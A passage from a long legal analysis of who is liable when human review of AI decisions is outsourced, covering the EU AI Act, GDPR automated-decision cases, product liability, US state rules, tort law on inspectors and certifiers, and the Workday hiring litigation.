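The AI Act's main rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, lending and education (Annex III), and AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices (Annex I). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites an official estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A general chatbot is not high-risk just because many people use it, so the rules do not apply to much of the outsourced work described so far, such as rating ChatGPT conversations.

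The retailer's system is high-risk even with hired reviewers. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification".

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The developer can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

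The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, which here is the retailer. Under its second paragraph, the deployer must assign oversight to "natural persons" with the competence, training, authority and support they need. The third paragraph leaves the deployer free to organise "its own resources and activities" when it carries out the developer's measures.

Neither paragraph says that these people must be employees. It would be odd to read the deployer's "own resources" as excluding a vendor's staff, because the phrase comes from a clause that protects the deployer's freedom. Article 4, on training people to understand AI, covers both staff and "other persons" who operate AI systems on a company's behalf. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, weakened the training duty but kept those words.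 The Act therefore almost certainly allows an outside reviewer, unless the developer's instructions call for somebody in-house.

Article 26(2) requires the retailer's reviewers to have authority and support. Reviewers have little authority if their firm loses money when they disagree too often, and they also lack support if they cannot see the application. On these facts, the retailer has probably breached Article 26(2) by setting up the arrangement, even if no reviewer has made a mistake.

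### Who pays the fine if the reviewer fails?

A regulator would pursue the retailer. The amended penalty rules, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, allow fines on deployers of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a small firm with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000.

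The list of parties that regulators can fine does not include a deployer's outside reviewers. The vendor could be fined if it were a deployer itself, meaning that it used the system under its own authority. It might be one if the retailer handed over its whole recruitment process and the vendor chose and ran the software, but a vendor that only checks a client's rejections is unlikely to qualify.

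Article 26(2) is about whom the deployer assigns and what it gives them to work with, so the retailer does not pay for every mistake. If the reviewers were well trained, had enough time and could freely overturn a rejection, but one misread a form, the retailer has probably complied and nobody pays a fine. The duty is weaker in this respect than a non-delegable duty at common law.

The Act is stricter about a different kind of outsourcing. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from a "notified body", an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. If a notified body subcontracts part of an assessment, Article 33 makes it fully responsible for the subcontractor's work. The Act has no equivalent rule for deployers that contract out human review.

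The legislation places few requirements on contracts. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the developer of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies tools or services used in it (reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*). The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the developer needs in order to comply. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this rule finable (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). But the rule covers only the developer's suppliers, so the retailer and its review vendor can agree on whatever terms they like, including that the vendor loses money when it overturns rejections.

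Deployers must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls the monitoring duty passive observation. Outsourcing could weaken it further. If the vendor's reviewers notice that the system rejects nearly everyone who has taken a career break, but nobody tells the retailer, it is unclear whether the retailer has reason to think the system presents a risk. A regulator could argue that a deployer with no arrangement for hearing from its reviewers had failed to monitor the system.

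Regulators may struggle to prove a breach. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that an authority can see whether a company assigned and trained somebody, but not whether that person could catch an error. Bauer runs a compliance firm and has a commercial interest in the argument, but the point is a good one. Laux and Ruschemeier reach a similar conclusion about automation bias. A single bad decision rarely proves it, so a regulator would probably need an expert to examine the working conditions and the time stamps on many decisions. When review is outsourced, the vendor may hold those records.

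They also find that the Act divides responsibility badly. It mentions automation bias only among the developer's duties, although the bias also depends on workload and working conditions, which the deployer controls. They would read Article 26 as requiring deployers to deal with the causes they control. That seems the better reading. It would make the retailer answerable for a workload of 900 cases a day even if the vendor chose the number, because the retailer chose the vendor and agreed the price.

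### When do these duties begin?

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council set two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring and lending.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, which would normally include a tool that reads chest scans.

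If a developer lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to that system only once its design changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, putting a single unit on the market before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A retailer could therefore buy an applicant-ranking system in 2029 and have none of these duties, because the developer first sold that model in 2026 and has not significantly changed its design. Developers update AI systems often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives them a reason to describe their updates as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

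### What does data protection law do about token review?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the retailer. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

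Europe's data protection authorities said in 2018 that a company cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a human who has no effect on them, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in April 2023, in a case that drivers brought after Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown that these investigations were much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody had given the drivers a hearing, and TaxiPoint reported that Uber had not made clear the reviewers' qualifications. According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, the court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, overturning the lower court on this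 point.

The Kraków reviewers worked in Uber's own office, so the case was not about outsourcing. A company that uses a vendor would find it harder to defend itself because it would need the same evidence, but the vendor would have it. The retailer would have to show who the reviewers were, what they looked at and how often they changed a result. A contract that says "all rejections are subject to human review" would not help much.

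The drivers won an order for information about how Uber had reached its decisions. When Uber did not fully comply, a court imposed penalty payments, which the drivers' union, ADCU, put at €584,000 (*Uber ordered to pay €584 000 in penalties*).

Eight months after the Amsterdam ruling, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, extended Article 22 to firms whose output other companies use to make decisions. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the National Law Review. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that only the banks that bought its scores made decisions. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court had noted that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".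 Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, as well as the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22.

A developer that runs a scoring service for many employers could be in SCHUFA's position if the employers' reviewers nearly always follow its scores. But frequent agreement does not prove that the review is a sham. If a system is right 98% of the time, careful reviewers ought to agree with it about 98% of the time. A court needs to know how they handle the other 2%, and it can find out only if somebody has kept a record or tested the reviewers with known errors.

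The AI Act will require more of reviewers than the GDPR does. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) observes that the wording of the GDPR's Article 22 concerns whether a human was part of the decision, while the AI Act's Article 14 requires the oversight to be effective. A good supervisor who watches the whole system and steps in occasionally may protect people better than someone who has to click on every case. But the retailer would still be subject to Article 22 with such a supervisor, because most rejections would go out before anyone had considered them.

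The GDPR is clearer than the AI Act about contractors. In a case about a Lithuanian Covid app, also from December 2023, the CJEU held that a regulator can fine a company for what a contractor does with personal data on its behalf, unless the contractor was acting for its own purposes or outside the agreed arrangement. Regulators can also fine the contractor for breaching its own legal duties. Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for harm caused by a breach, under Article 82. The rejected applicant would therefore do better to complain that the retailer made an unlawful automated decision than to complain that it chose poor reviewers.

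EU legislators may still change these rules. The Council of the EU announced in October that the member states had agreed a position on amending the GDPR (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations with the Parliament were still to come. The existing Article 22 therefore remains in force.

### Does a careless reviewer reduce the developer's liability?

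The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation rather than fines. Member states must have it in national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, which expressly include software, so the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

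Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the injury. Suppose the case of the patient whose tumour both the AI tool and the outside radiologist missed had arisen in an EU country under the new rules. If the tool was defective and her loss was €1 million, she could claim all of it from the tool's developer, which could not deduct a share for the radiologist. The developer could then try to recover part of the money from the review firm, if national law allows. A contract between the developer and the hospital could not take away her claim.

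The developer's best argument would be that the tool was not defective, because it was sold for use with a radiologist and nobody is entitled to expect perfection from one half of a two-part check. Courts will have to consider the instructions, but they must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. A developer that knows its customers allow ninety seconds per scan will have trouble relying on instructions that assume a slower review.

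Bauer notes that the directive also helps claimants with evidence. Courts can order a defendant to disclose documents, and can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. They can also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a system that nobody can effectively oversee may break such a rule.

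The directive is of little use against the people who did the checking. It covers manufacturers, importers and some other sellers, but not a hospital that merely uses the tool. It also does not apply to services as such, and a vendor that supplies reviewers sells a service. The directive compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data, so it does not help the rejected job applicant, who has suffered none of these.

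A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for fault by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer finds no successor under discussion. The directive would have helped less in cases involving human review, because its preamble excluded those in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then made the decision. The rationale was that such harm is no harder to trace than harm from any other human mistake, which seems less plausible when the person approves 900 recommendations a day.

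### How do banks and drug companies handle outsourced duties?

Financial regulators leave responsibility with the company that outsources. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers the digital services that banks, insurers and other financial firms buy. Under Article 28, a firm that uses an outside provider remains fully responsible for its legal obligations. If the service supports an important function, the contract must let the firm and its regulator inspect and audit the provider. A vendor that reviews a bank's AI decisions through its own software platform could well fall within DORA. A vendor that only supplies staff probably would not, but the EU's general guidelines on bank outsourcing also hold the bank responsible.

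In June 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other American banking regulators likewise said in joint guidance that a bank's use of third parties does not reduce its responsibility to operate safely and obey the law. Under the guidance, banks should investigate a vendor before hiring it, negotiate access to information, monitor the work, and plan for the end of the contract. The guidance isn't binding in itself, but examiners can criticise a bank for unsafe practices.

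The bank is responsible for its vendor either way, so it has no reason to supervise less. The AI Act also relies partly on this approach, since Article 26(5) provides that a financial institution meets its duty to monitor a high-risk system by complying with the governance rules of financial services law.

The company responsible for an American drug trial, called the sponsor, often hires a contract research organisation to run it. Here, by contrast, a federal rule, 21 CFR 312.52, lets the sponsor transfer some or all of its regulatory obligations to that firm. The transfer must be in writing, and if it is partial, the document must describe each obligation that the contractor takes on. Any obligation it doesn't describe stays with the sponsor. A contractor that fails to meet an obligation it has taken on faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor would.

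Under a rule like this, the retailer and its vendor would have to write down who trains the reviewers, who sets their caseload and who reports problems. The vendor could no longer say that oversight was its client's concern, and the retailer would keep any duty they left out. Both changes would improve on the AI Act, which lets a deployer hire a vendor without recording who does what.

The drug rule lets a sponsor transfer a duty to a firm that lacks the money or power to perform it, a weakness that would be worse in AI review. Large research organisations have reputations and assets to lose, but a small review vendor may have little of either, and a fine would close it without affecting its client. Even in drug trials, the transfer is less complete than the rule suggests. International good-practice standards, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adopted as guidance, leave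 ultimate responsibility for the trial with the sponsor. The rule also covers only duties to the regulator, and does not require an injured patient to sue the contractor instead of the sponsor.

Legislators can combine the two models. The GDPR already does so to a degree, since the hiring company is responsible for its contractor and the contractor has duties of its own.

### Which American states require human review?

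The United States has no general federal law on human review of AI decisions, and most of the state AI laws in force in 2026 don't require it either. An Illinois law restricts discriminatory uses of AI in employment and requires employers to tell workers about its use. Texas's general AI law bans the use of AI for certain harmful purposes. Both laws took effect on 1 January 2026, and neither requires a private company to have a person check the system's decisions. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would let people appeal adverse decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, with human review where technically feasible. Its legislature then postponed the start to 30 June 2026, while businesses pressed for a rewrite.

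Health insurance is the main exception. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional, rather than an AI tool, to make any decision to deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. The law expressly covers insurers that work through an outside firm that uses such a tool. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to personally review each such denial, using independent judgment and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

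In Texas, companies that review claims for insurers must register with the state, and since September 2025 they may not use an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. As under the drug-trial rule, the contractor answers directly to the regulator, but its duty comes from the statute and does not depend on what the insurer chose to transfer.

California's privacy regulations contain the most precise American definition of real human review. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. A company's technology can fall outside these rules only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. If the reviewer does not meet all three conditions, the company must tell people about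 the technology beforehand, explain its use on request, and generally let them opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a qualified human instead.

The regulations took effect in January 2026, but companies already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties. The Portuguese vendor's reviewers would fail the test because they never see the application. If the retailer used the same arrangement for jobs in California, the state would therefore treat its rejections as automated, much as the Amsterdam court treated Uber's.

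## When can injured people sue the outside firm that did the checking?

An injured person can sometimes sue an overseer directly, even without having a contract with it. Her chances are best if she was physically injured and the overseer had agreed to do safety work that protects people like her. They are much worse if she lost only money. She may need to sue the overseer if the hiring company is bankrupt, or if that company is not liable for the mistakes of an overseer it hired as an independent contractor.

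An overseer sued by an injured person will argue that it made its promises to somebody else. When the clinics' chatbot gave a patient ten times the right dose, the review vendor had promised the clinics that its staff would read every answer about a dose. Normally only the clinics can sue if the vendor breaks that promise, and English judges once thought that an injured outsider therefore had no claim. In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), a mail coach collapsed and lamed its driver, and the court refused to let him sue the contractor who had promised the Postmaster General to keep the coach in repair. Courts no longer think that a contract with one person rules out a duty of care to another, but the injured person still has to show why the duty exists.

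### Taking over someone else's safety duty

American courts often start from section 324A of the Second Restatement of Torts, which the Georgia Supreme Court called the majority rule when it adopted it in *Huggins v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Company* (1980). The section applies to a firm that agrees, for money or for nothing, to provide a service that it should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. If the firm does the work carelessly and the third person suffers physical harm as a result, the firm is liable if at least one of these conditions is also met:

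- The firm's carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The firm had undertaken to perform a duty that its client owed to the third person.
- The harm happened because the client or the third person relied on the firm.

The patient would struggle to show that the vendor increased her risk. The chatbot made the mistake, and a reviewer who misses it leaves her in the same danger as if nobody had checked. She would have a stronger argument if the reviewer had changed a correct dose to a wrong one. Reliance is more promising, because the clinics may have stopped asking a pharmacist to check doses once they had hired the vendor. The clinics' reliance is enough, even if the patient had never heard of the vendor. But she would need evidence of what the clinics would have done without the vendor.

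Her best argument is that the vendor took over a duty, because the clinics owe their patients reasonable care over the doses they recommend and paid the vendor to provide part of that care. She can prove this from the contract, without guessing what the clinics would otherwise have done. The same argument applies to most outsourced oversight that protects people's physical safety, because the client is usually paying someone to do what it would otherwise have to do itself.

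In 2018, a California appeal court considered this kind of claim after a tractor ran over and killed a 19-year-old worker at a dairy. A few months before the death, the dairy had hired a consultant under a handshake agreement, for $24,000 a year, to help with staffing and safety. Less than a month before the death, the consultant had inspected the site and held a safety meeting, which the tractor driver attended. The consultant argued that it had only helped the dairy, which remained responsible for its workers. The court held that a safety consultant can owe workers a duty even if it takes over only part of the employer's job, and sent the case back to decide what this consultant had agreed to do. The court also rejected the argument that the consultant could owe no duty because the dairy's own duty was non-delegable. A non-delegable duty keeps the client liable when it hires a contractor,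 but does not protect the contractor from liability.

Other American courts have been stricter, requiring the outsider to have replaced the client's own precautions, not just added to them. A review vendor would have a stronger defence under that test if its client could show that it had kept its own checks. The Californian court pointed out that many of the stricter cases involved parent companies or government inspectors, not paid consultants. The court's view seems better suited to a vendor that charges for safety work, because under the stricter test, if the client and the vendor both checked half-heartedly, the patient might be able to sue only one of them.

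The firm must still have agreed to protect somebody, and agreeing to take measurements does not necessarily count. Kansas courts require proof that the firm took on an obligation to provide services for someone else's benefit, or intended to do so. Midpage's *Reeser v. NGK North American, Inc* summarises a Pennsylvania case about an engineering firm that measured a beryllium plant's emissions in 1971 and 1982. The firm found that the emissions exceeded federal limits and told the plant's owners, but not the government or the neighbours. A resident who blamed the emissions for her lung disease sued the firm under section 324A, and the trial court ruled for the firm.

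Whether injured people can sue the firm therefore depends heavily on the wording of its contract. The contractors who rate Copilot's edited images work on picture quality, so their employer has probably not undertaken to protect the people in the photographs. A vendor that agrees to read conversations for signs of suicide and report them to the developer has undertaken work meant to protect users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the developer OpenAI in California, alleging that its software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. If a developer had paid an outside firm to read such flags and the firm had ignored them, the parents would have a good argument that they could sue the firm too.

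### Claims for lost money

Section 324A does not cover purely financial loss. Courts worry that one careless statement can cost many people far more money in total than the person who made it could have expected or insured against.

The classic American case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). Accountants certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer and gave it 32 signed copies, knowing that it would show them to lenders. The importer was insolvent, and one of its lenders sued the accountants. Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to make them liable for carelessness "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He did let the lender go to trial on fraud, because certifying something without genuinely believing it goes beyond carelessness. A firm that evaluates AI systems would face the same risk of a fraud claim if it signed a report it knew had no real basis.

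In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), a company that had bought shares in an electronics firm and then taken it over sued the firm's auditors. The company said the audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when the firm had lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, held that the auditors owed the buyer no duty, because the law required the audit to help shareholders supervise the firm's managers, not to help investors pick shares. The judges said that a new duty of care requires that the harm be foreseeable, that the relationship be close enough (known as proximity), and that imposing the duty be fair, just and reasonable.

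Auditors can still owe a duty to someone outside the contract if they know that person will rely on their work for a particular purpose. Many American courts take a similar approach under section 552 of the Second Restatement. Suppose an evaluator sends its report to the chain of clinics, knowing that the clinics will use it to decide whether to buy the chatbot. If the evaluator prepared the report carelessly and the clinics have to scrap the chatbot, they have a reasonable claim for the wasted money. A company that found the same report on the evaluator's website probably has no such claim.

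### Ships and aircraft

Even physical damage does not always give the victim a claim against the checker. In 1986 the cargo ship *Nicholas H* developed cracks in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor from a classification society, a private body that inspects ships and certifies their condition, first recommended permanent repairs but later agreed that the ship could continue after temporary welding. The ship sank about a week later with about $6 million of cargo. The law capped the shipowner's liability, so the cargo owners recovered only about $500,000 from the shipowner and sued the society for the rest.

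In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock* (1995), the House of Lords rejected cargo owners' claim against a ship classification society by four to one, even though it assumed that the society's surveyor had been careless. The majority did not think a duty of care would be fair, just and reasonable. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who both bought insurance. If the society were liable too, it would need another layer of insurance, which shipowners would end up paying for. The judges also feared that societies would become reluctant to survey damaged ships.

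Three years later the Court of Appeal decided *Perrett v Collins* (1998) the other way. A passenger was injured when a home-built light aircraft crashed on a test flight. He said the builder had fitted a gearbox that did not suit the propeller, and that an inspector had still certified the aircraft as fit to fly. The court held that both the inspector and the flying association he worked for owed the passenger a duty of care. The aircraft could not lawfully fly without a certificate, and the passenger had to trust that whoever issued it had been careful.

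The passenger was physically injured and had not agreed with anyone on how to divide the risk, whereas the cargo owners had suffered an insurable loss. A patient given the wrong dose is much more like the passenger. A bank that loses money because a vendor's reviewers approved bad loans is more like the cargo owners, since it could have bargained over the risk and insured against it. If an AI system at a factory destroys stored goods, the firm that certified the system could escape liability under *Marc Rich*, especially if the owner of the goods was insured. That result is defensible, although Lord Lloyd, dissenting in that case, saw no good reason to excuse a surveyor whose carelessness had caused physical property to be lost at sea.

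### The certifier of the PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled breast implants with a cheap, unauthorised gel. It sold nearly a million defective implants between 2001 and 2010. EU rules required an outside body to assess PIP's quality system, and PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the certifier made thirteen checks at PIP's premises between 1997 and 2010 without finding a breach. PIP went into liquidation after the scandal broke, and thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland instead.

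One of them, a German who wanted €40,000, took her case to the EU's highest court. Wery (2017) explains in *Dispositif médical non conforme* that the court's 2017 ruling, widely reported as a victory for the certifier, was only partly in its favour. A certifier has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or go through the manufacturer's business records, but it must do everything necessary to meet its obligations if there are signs that a device may not meet the rules. The court left it to each country's law to decide whether patients could claim damages.

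Courts then reached opposite results about the same certifier and the same fraud. In *PIP breast implants* (2023), TÜV Rheinland counts more than 240 German decisions that dismissed claims against it, and others in Belgium, Italy and Spain. The company argues that it certified PIP's quality system but never tested an implant, and that PIP systematically hid all evidence of the other gel. A French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for fraud, including fraud against TÜV Rheinland.

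The French courts thought the certifier should have become suspicious. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, pointed to purchase records available to the auditors, which showed that PIP had bought too little authorised gel to fill the implants it was making, and none in 2004. The auditors had also noted large and repeated departures from the approved system in sterilisation and complaint handling. These signs justified an unannounced visit to the factory and its stores. The court therefore overturned a ruling that had made the certifier liable only from September 2006, and sent the cases to the Lyon appeal court to decide the remaining issues.

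The certifier had contracted out part of the work to a French company in the same group. According to the Cour de cassation, that company's auditors played down the problems they found, recommended keeping the certificate and grew closer to PIP. The court held the company liable too, although its job was to help the certifier and it had promised the patients nothing. A subcontractor that supplies reviewers to an AI review vendor could be liable in the same way.

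In February 2021 the French appeal court in Aix-en-Provence awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021). Two years later it awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). The Cour de cassation confirmed in January and June 2024 that the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

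Much of the disagreement between the German and French courts is about what an honest but passive checker should have noticed. The French view is more convincing on the gel, because anyone who compared the gel purchases with the number of implants could see that they did not match, without special powers to search the factory. An AI auditor could face a similar mismatch. Suppose a developer states that people read every flagged conversation, but its records show 3 million flagged conversations and 2,000 hours of reviewers' time, or 2.4 seconds per conversation. An auditor that had both figures would find it hard to say that the developer had deceived it.

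The French reasoning could apply quite directly to AI in Europe. Manufacturers put the CE mark on a product to declare that it meets EU rules, and the Cour de cassation said that the mark makes users trust that somebody has strictly checked how the product is made. High-risk AI systems will carry the same mark under the AI Act, and some will need a certificate from the same kind of outside body.

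### What if an evaluator wrongly clears an AI model?

Suppose an evaluator reports that the chatbot's medical answers are accurate, and the clinics buy the chatbot because of the report. The chatbot then recommends a dose that kills a patient, and her family wants to sue the evaluator.

Injured people have a fair chance of showing that the evaluator owed them a duty of care. The evaluator knew that the developer would use the report to sell the chatbot to clinics, and that a wrong answer about a medicine can kill. Courts have allowed such claims against product testers. In 1967, an American court let a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher sue Underwriters' Laboratories, which had approved the design. The evaluator would reply that, unlike the aircraft inspector in *Perrett*, it had no power to keep the product off the market. This argument is weaker if the developer had promised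 not to release the chatbot without a favourable report.

The family may have trouble showing reliance under section 324A, which counts only reliance by the evaluator's client or the injured person. The client was the developer, which may have intended to release the chatbot anyway, and the patient had never heard of the report. The clinics did rely on it, but they were neither the client nor the injured person. The family could instead use section 311 of the Second Restatement, which makes a person who carelessly gives false information liable if somebody reasonably acts on it and physically harms a third person whom the giver should have expected to be in danger.

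Causation could easily defeat the claim. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous dose once in every 10,000 questions about medicines, and the evaluator carelessly skipped a planned test of 1,000 such questions. The test would have had about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999^1,000) of catching at least one dangerous answer. The family would probably lose, because the test would most likely have missed the fault anyway. A test needs about 7,000 questions to have an even chance of finding a fault this rare. The family would have to persuade the court that a careful evaluator would have asked more than that, which may be realistic if a computer can mark the answers cheaply. They must also show that, if the report had been correct, the developer would have fixed the fault or the clinics would not have bought the chatbot.

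An evaluator will usually have a disclaimer, and a clear one often defeats a claim for financial loss. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the House of Lords accepted that a bank could owe a duty to a company that relied on its careless credit reference, but the company lost because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". Disclaimers are much less effective against a claim for injury. In the United Kingdom, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops a business from using a notice to exclude liability for negligence that causes death or injury. In the United States, a patient who never saw or accepted a disclaimer will have a strong argument that it does not bind her.

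By contrast, a statement of what the evaluator did and did not test limits what it took on in the first place. METR's statement that it had not tried to assess a model's alignment would make it very difficult to sue METR for missing an alignment problem. Such statements are honest and useful, but they also give an evaluator a reason to promise little. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, they could rule out significant deception by the company. An auditor that promised the highest level could hardly argue, as TÜV Rheinland did, that its client had fooled it.

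Auditors with deeper access also have more chances to see a warning sign and be liable for ignoring it. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith, provided that they follow established good practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability. Without these conditions, a safe harbour could wrongly protect an auditor who saw the equivalent of PIP's gel purchases and did nothing.

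### Can a vendor be liable as the employer's agent?

The woman the French retailer's system rejected has lost a job opportunity, not her health, so in a common-law country she would probably have no negligence claim against the review vendor. She could have a claim under discrimination law. American employment discrimination statutes apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer, and in some cases an applicant can win without proving that anyone was careless or meant to discriminate.

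Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through software from the American company Workday. He got none of them and was often rejected within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains that Judge Rita Lin let part of the case go ahead in July 2024 on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday and so made it their agent. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those about disparate impact, meaning practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group. She also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates for employers, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

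Judge Lin distinguished software that takes part in the decision from software that only applies the employer's own criteria. A company that makes spreadsheet software does not become an agent when an employer uses it to filter out everyone over forty. Mobley alleged that Workday's software, by contrast, recommended some candidates and rejected others.

No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she let further claims proceed, including one that the software may treat gaps in employment as a sign of disability, according to FMG Law. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up the age group and refuse permission for other nationwide class claims, which could cover millions of applicants. Workday calls itself "a software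 vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

The reasoning would apply at least as well to a review vendor. Judge Lin saw nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating a job to software from delegating it to a person. Chang likewise concludes that it matters whether the employer has handed over the choice of applicants, not whether people or software make it. If an American employer gave outside reviewers the final say over rejections, the vendor would be a more conventional agent than Workday, because recruiters and staffing agencies have long faced this kind of liability.

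Suing the review vendor is harder if its reviewers approve nearly everything. Chang argues that when recruiters almost never override a recommendation, the software's supplier is the agent, because the software is in effect making the decision. A review vendor might then say that its own staff decided nothing. That defense would be perverse, because the vendor would be safer the less its reviewers thought about each case. A court could avoid this by looking at the power the employer gave the vendor, whether or not the reviewers used it. The software supplier and the review vendor would then both be agents, and the employer would remain liable too.

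Mobley's theory depends on the wording of employment statutes, so it does not help the patient with the wrong dose or someone a chatbot has defamed. Other courts may also disagree with Judge Lin. The federal agency that enforces these statutes withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, but Chang argues that the withdrawal does not affect Mobley's theory, because the theory rests on the ordinary legal meaning of "agent". California has written the idea into its regulations, which since October 2025 have defined an agent as anyone who acts for an employer, directly or indirectly, to perform a function that employers traditionally perform, including when an automated system does all or part of the work. A firm that California employers pay to check an AI system's rejections would easily fit that definition.

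## What happens to the individual reviewer who makes the wrong call?

In English and American law, a reviewer who carelessly injures somebody is personally liable, even if the reviewer was working for someone else. Claimants seldom pursue the reviewer, because a person earning $15 an hour cannot pay for a serious injury and an employer or its insurer usually can. A reviewer is more likely to lose the job than to pay damages. But if somebody dies, a prosecutor may charge the reviewer with a crime, and the reviewer would have to serve any sentence personally.

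In theory, an employer that has paid for an employee's mistake can try to get the money back from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords allowed this against a lorry driver who had carelessly injured his father, a workmate. The decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims against employees unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct, but that agreement does not cover freelance reviewers.

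Two incidents with self-driving cars, one fatal and one harmless, show what can happen to the person who was supposed to catch the car's mistakes. Neither is clearly a case of outsourcing, because Uber employed the person in the first and Waymo has not said who employs the person in the second.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel of a Volvo that Uber's self-driving unit was testing in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and her job was to watch the road and take over if it failed. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her.

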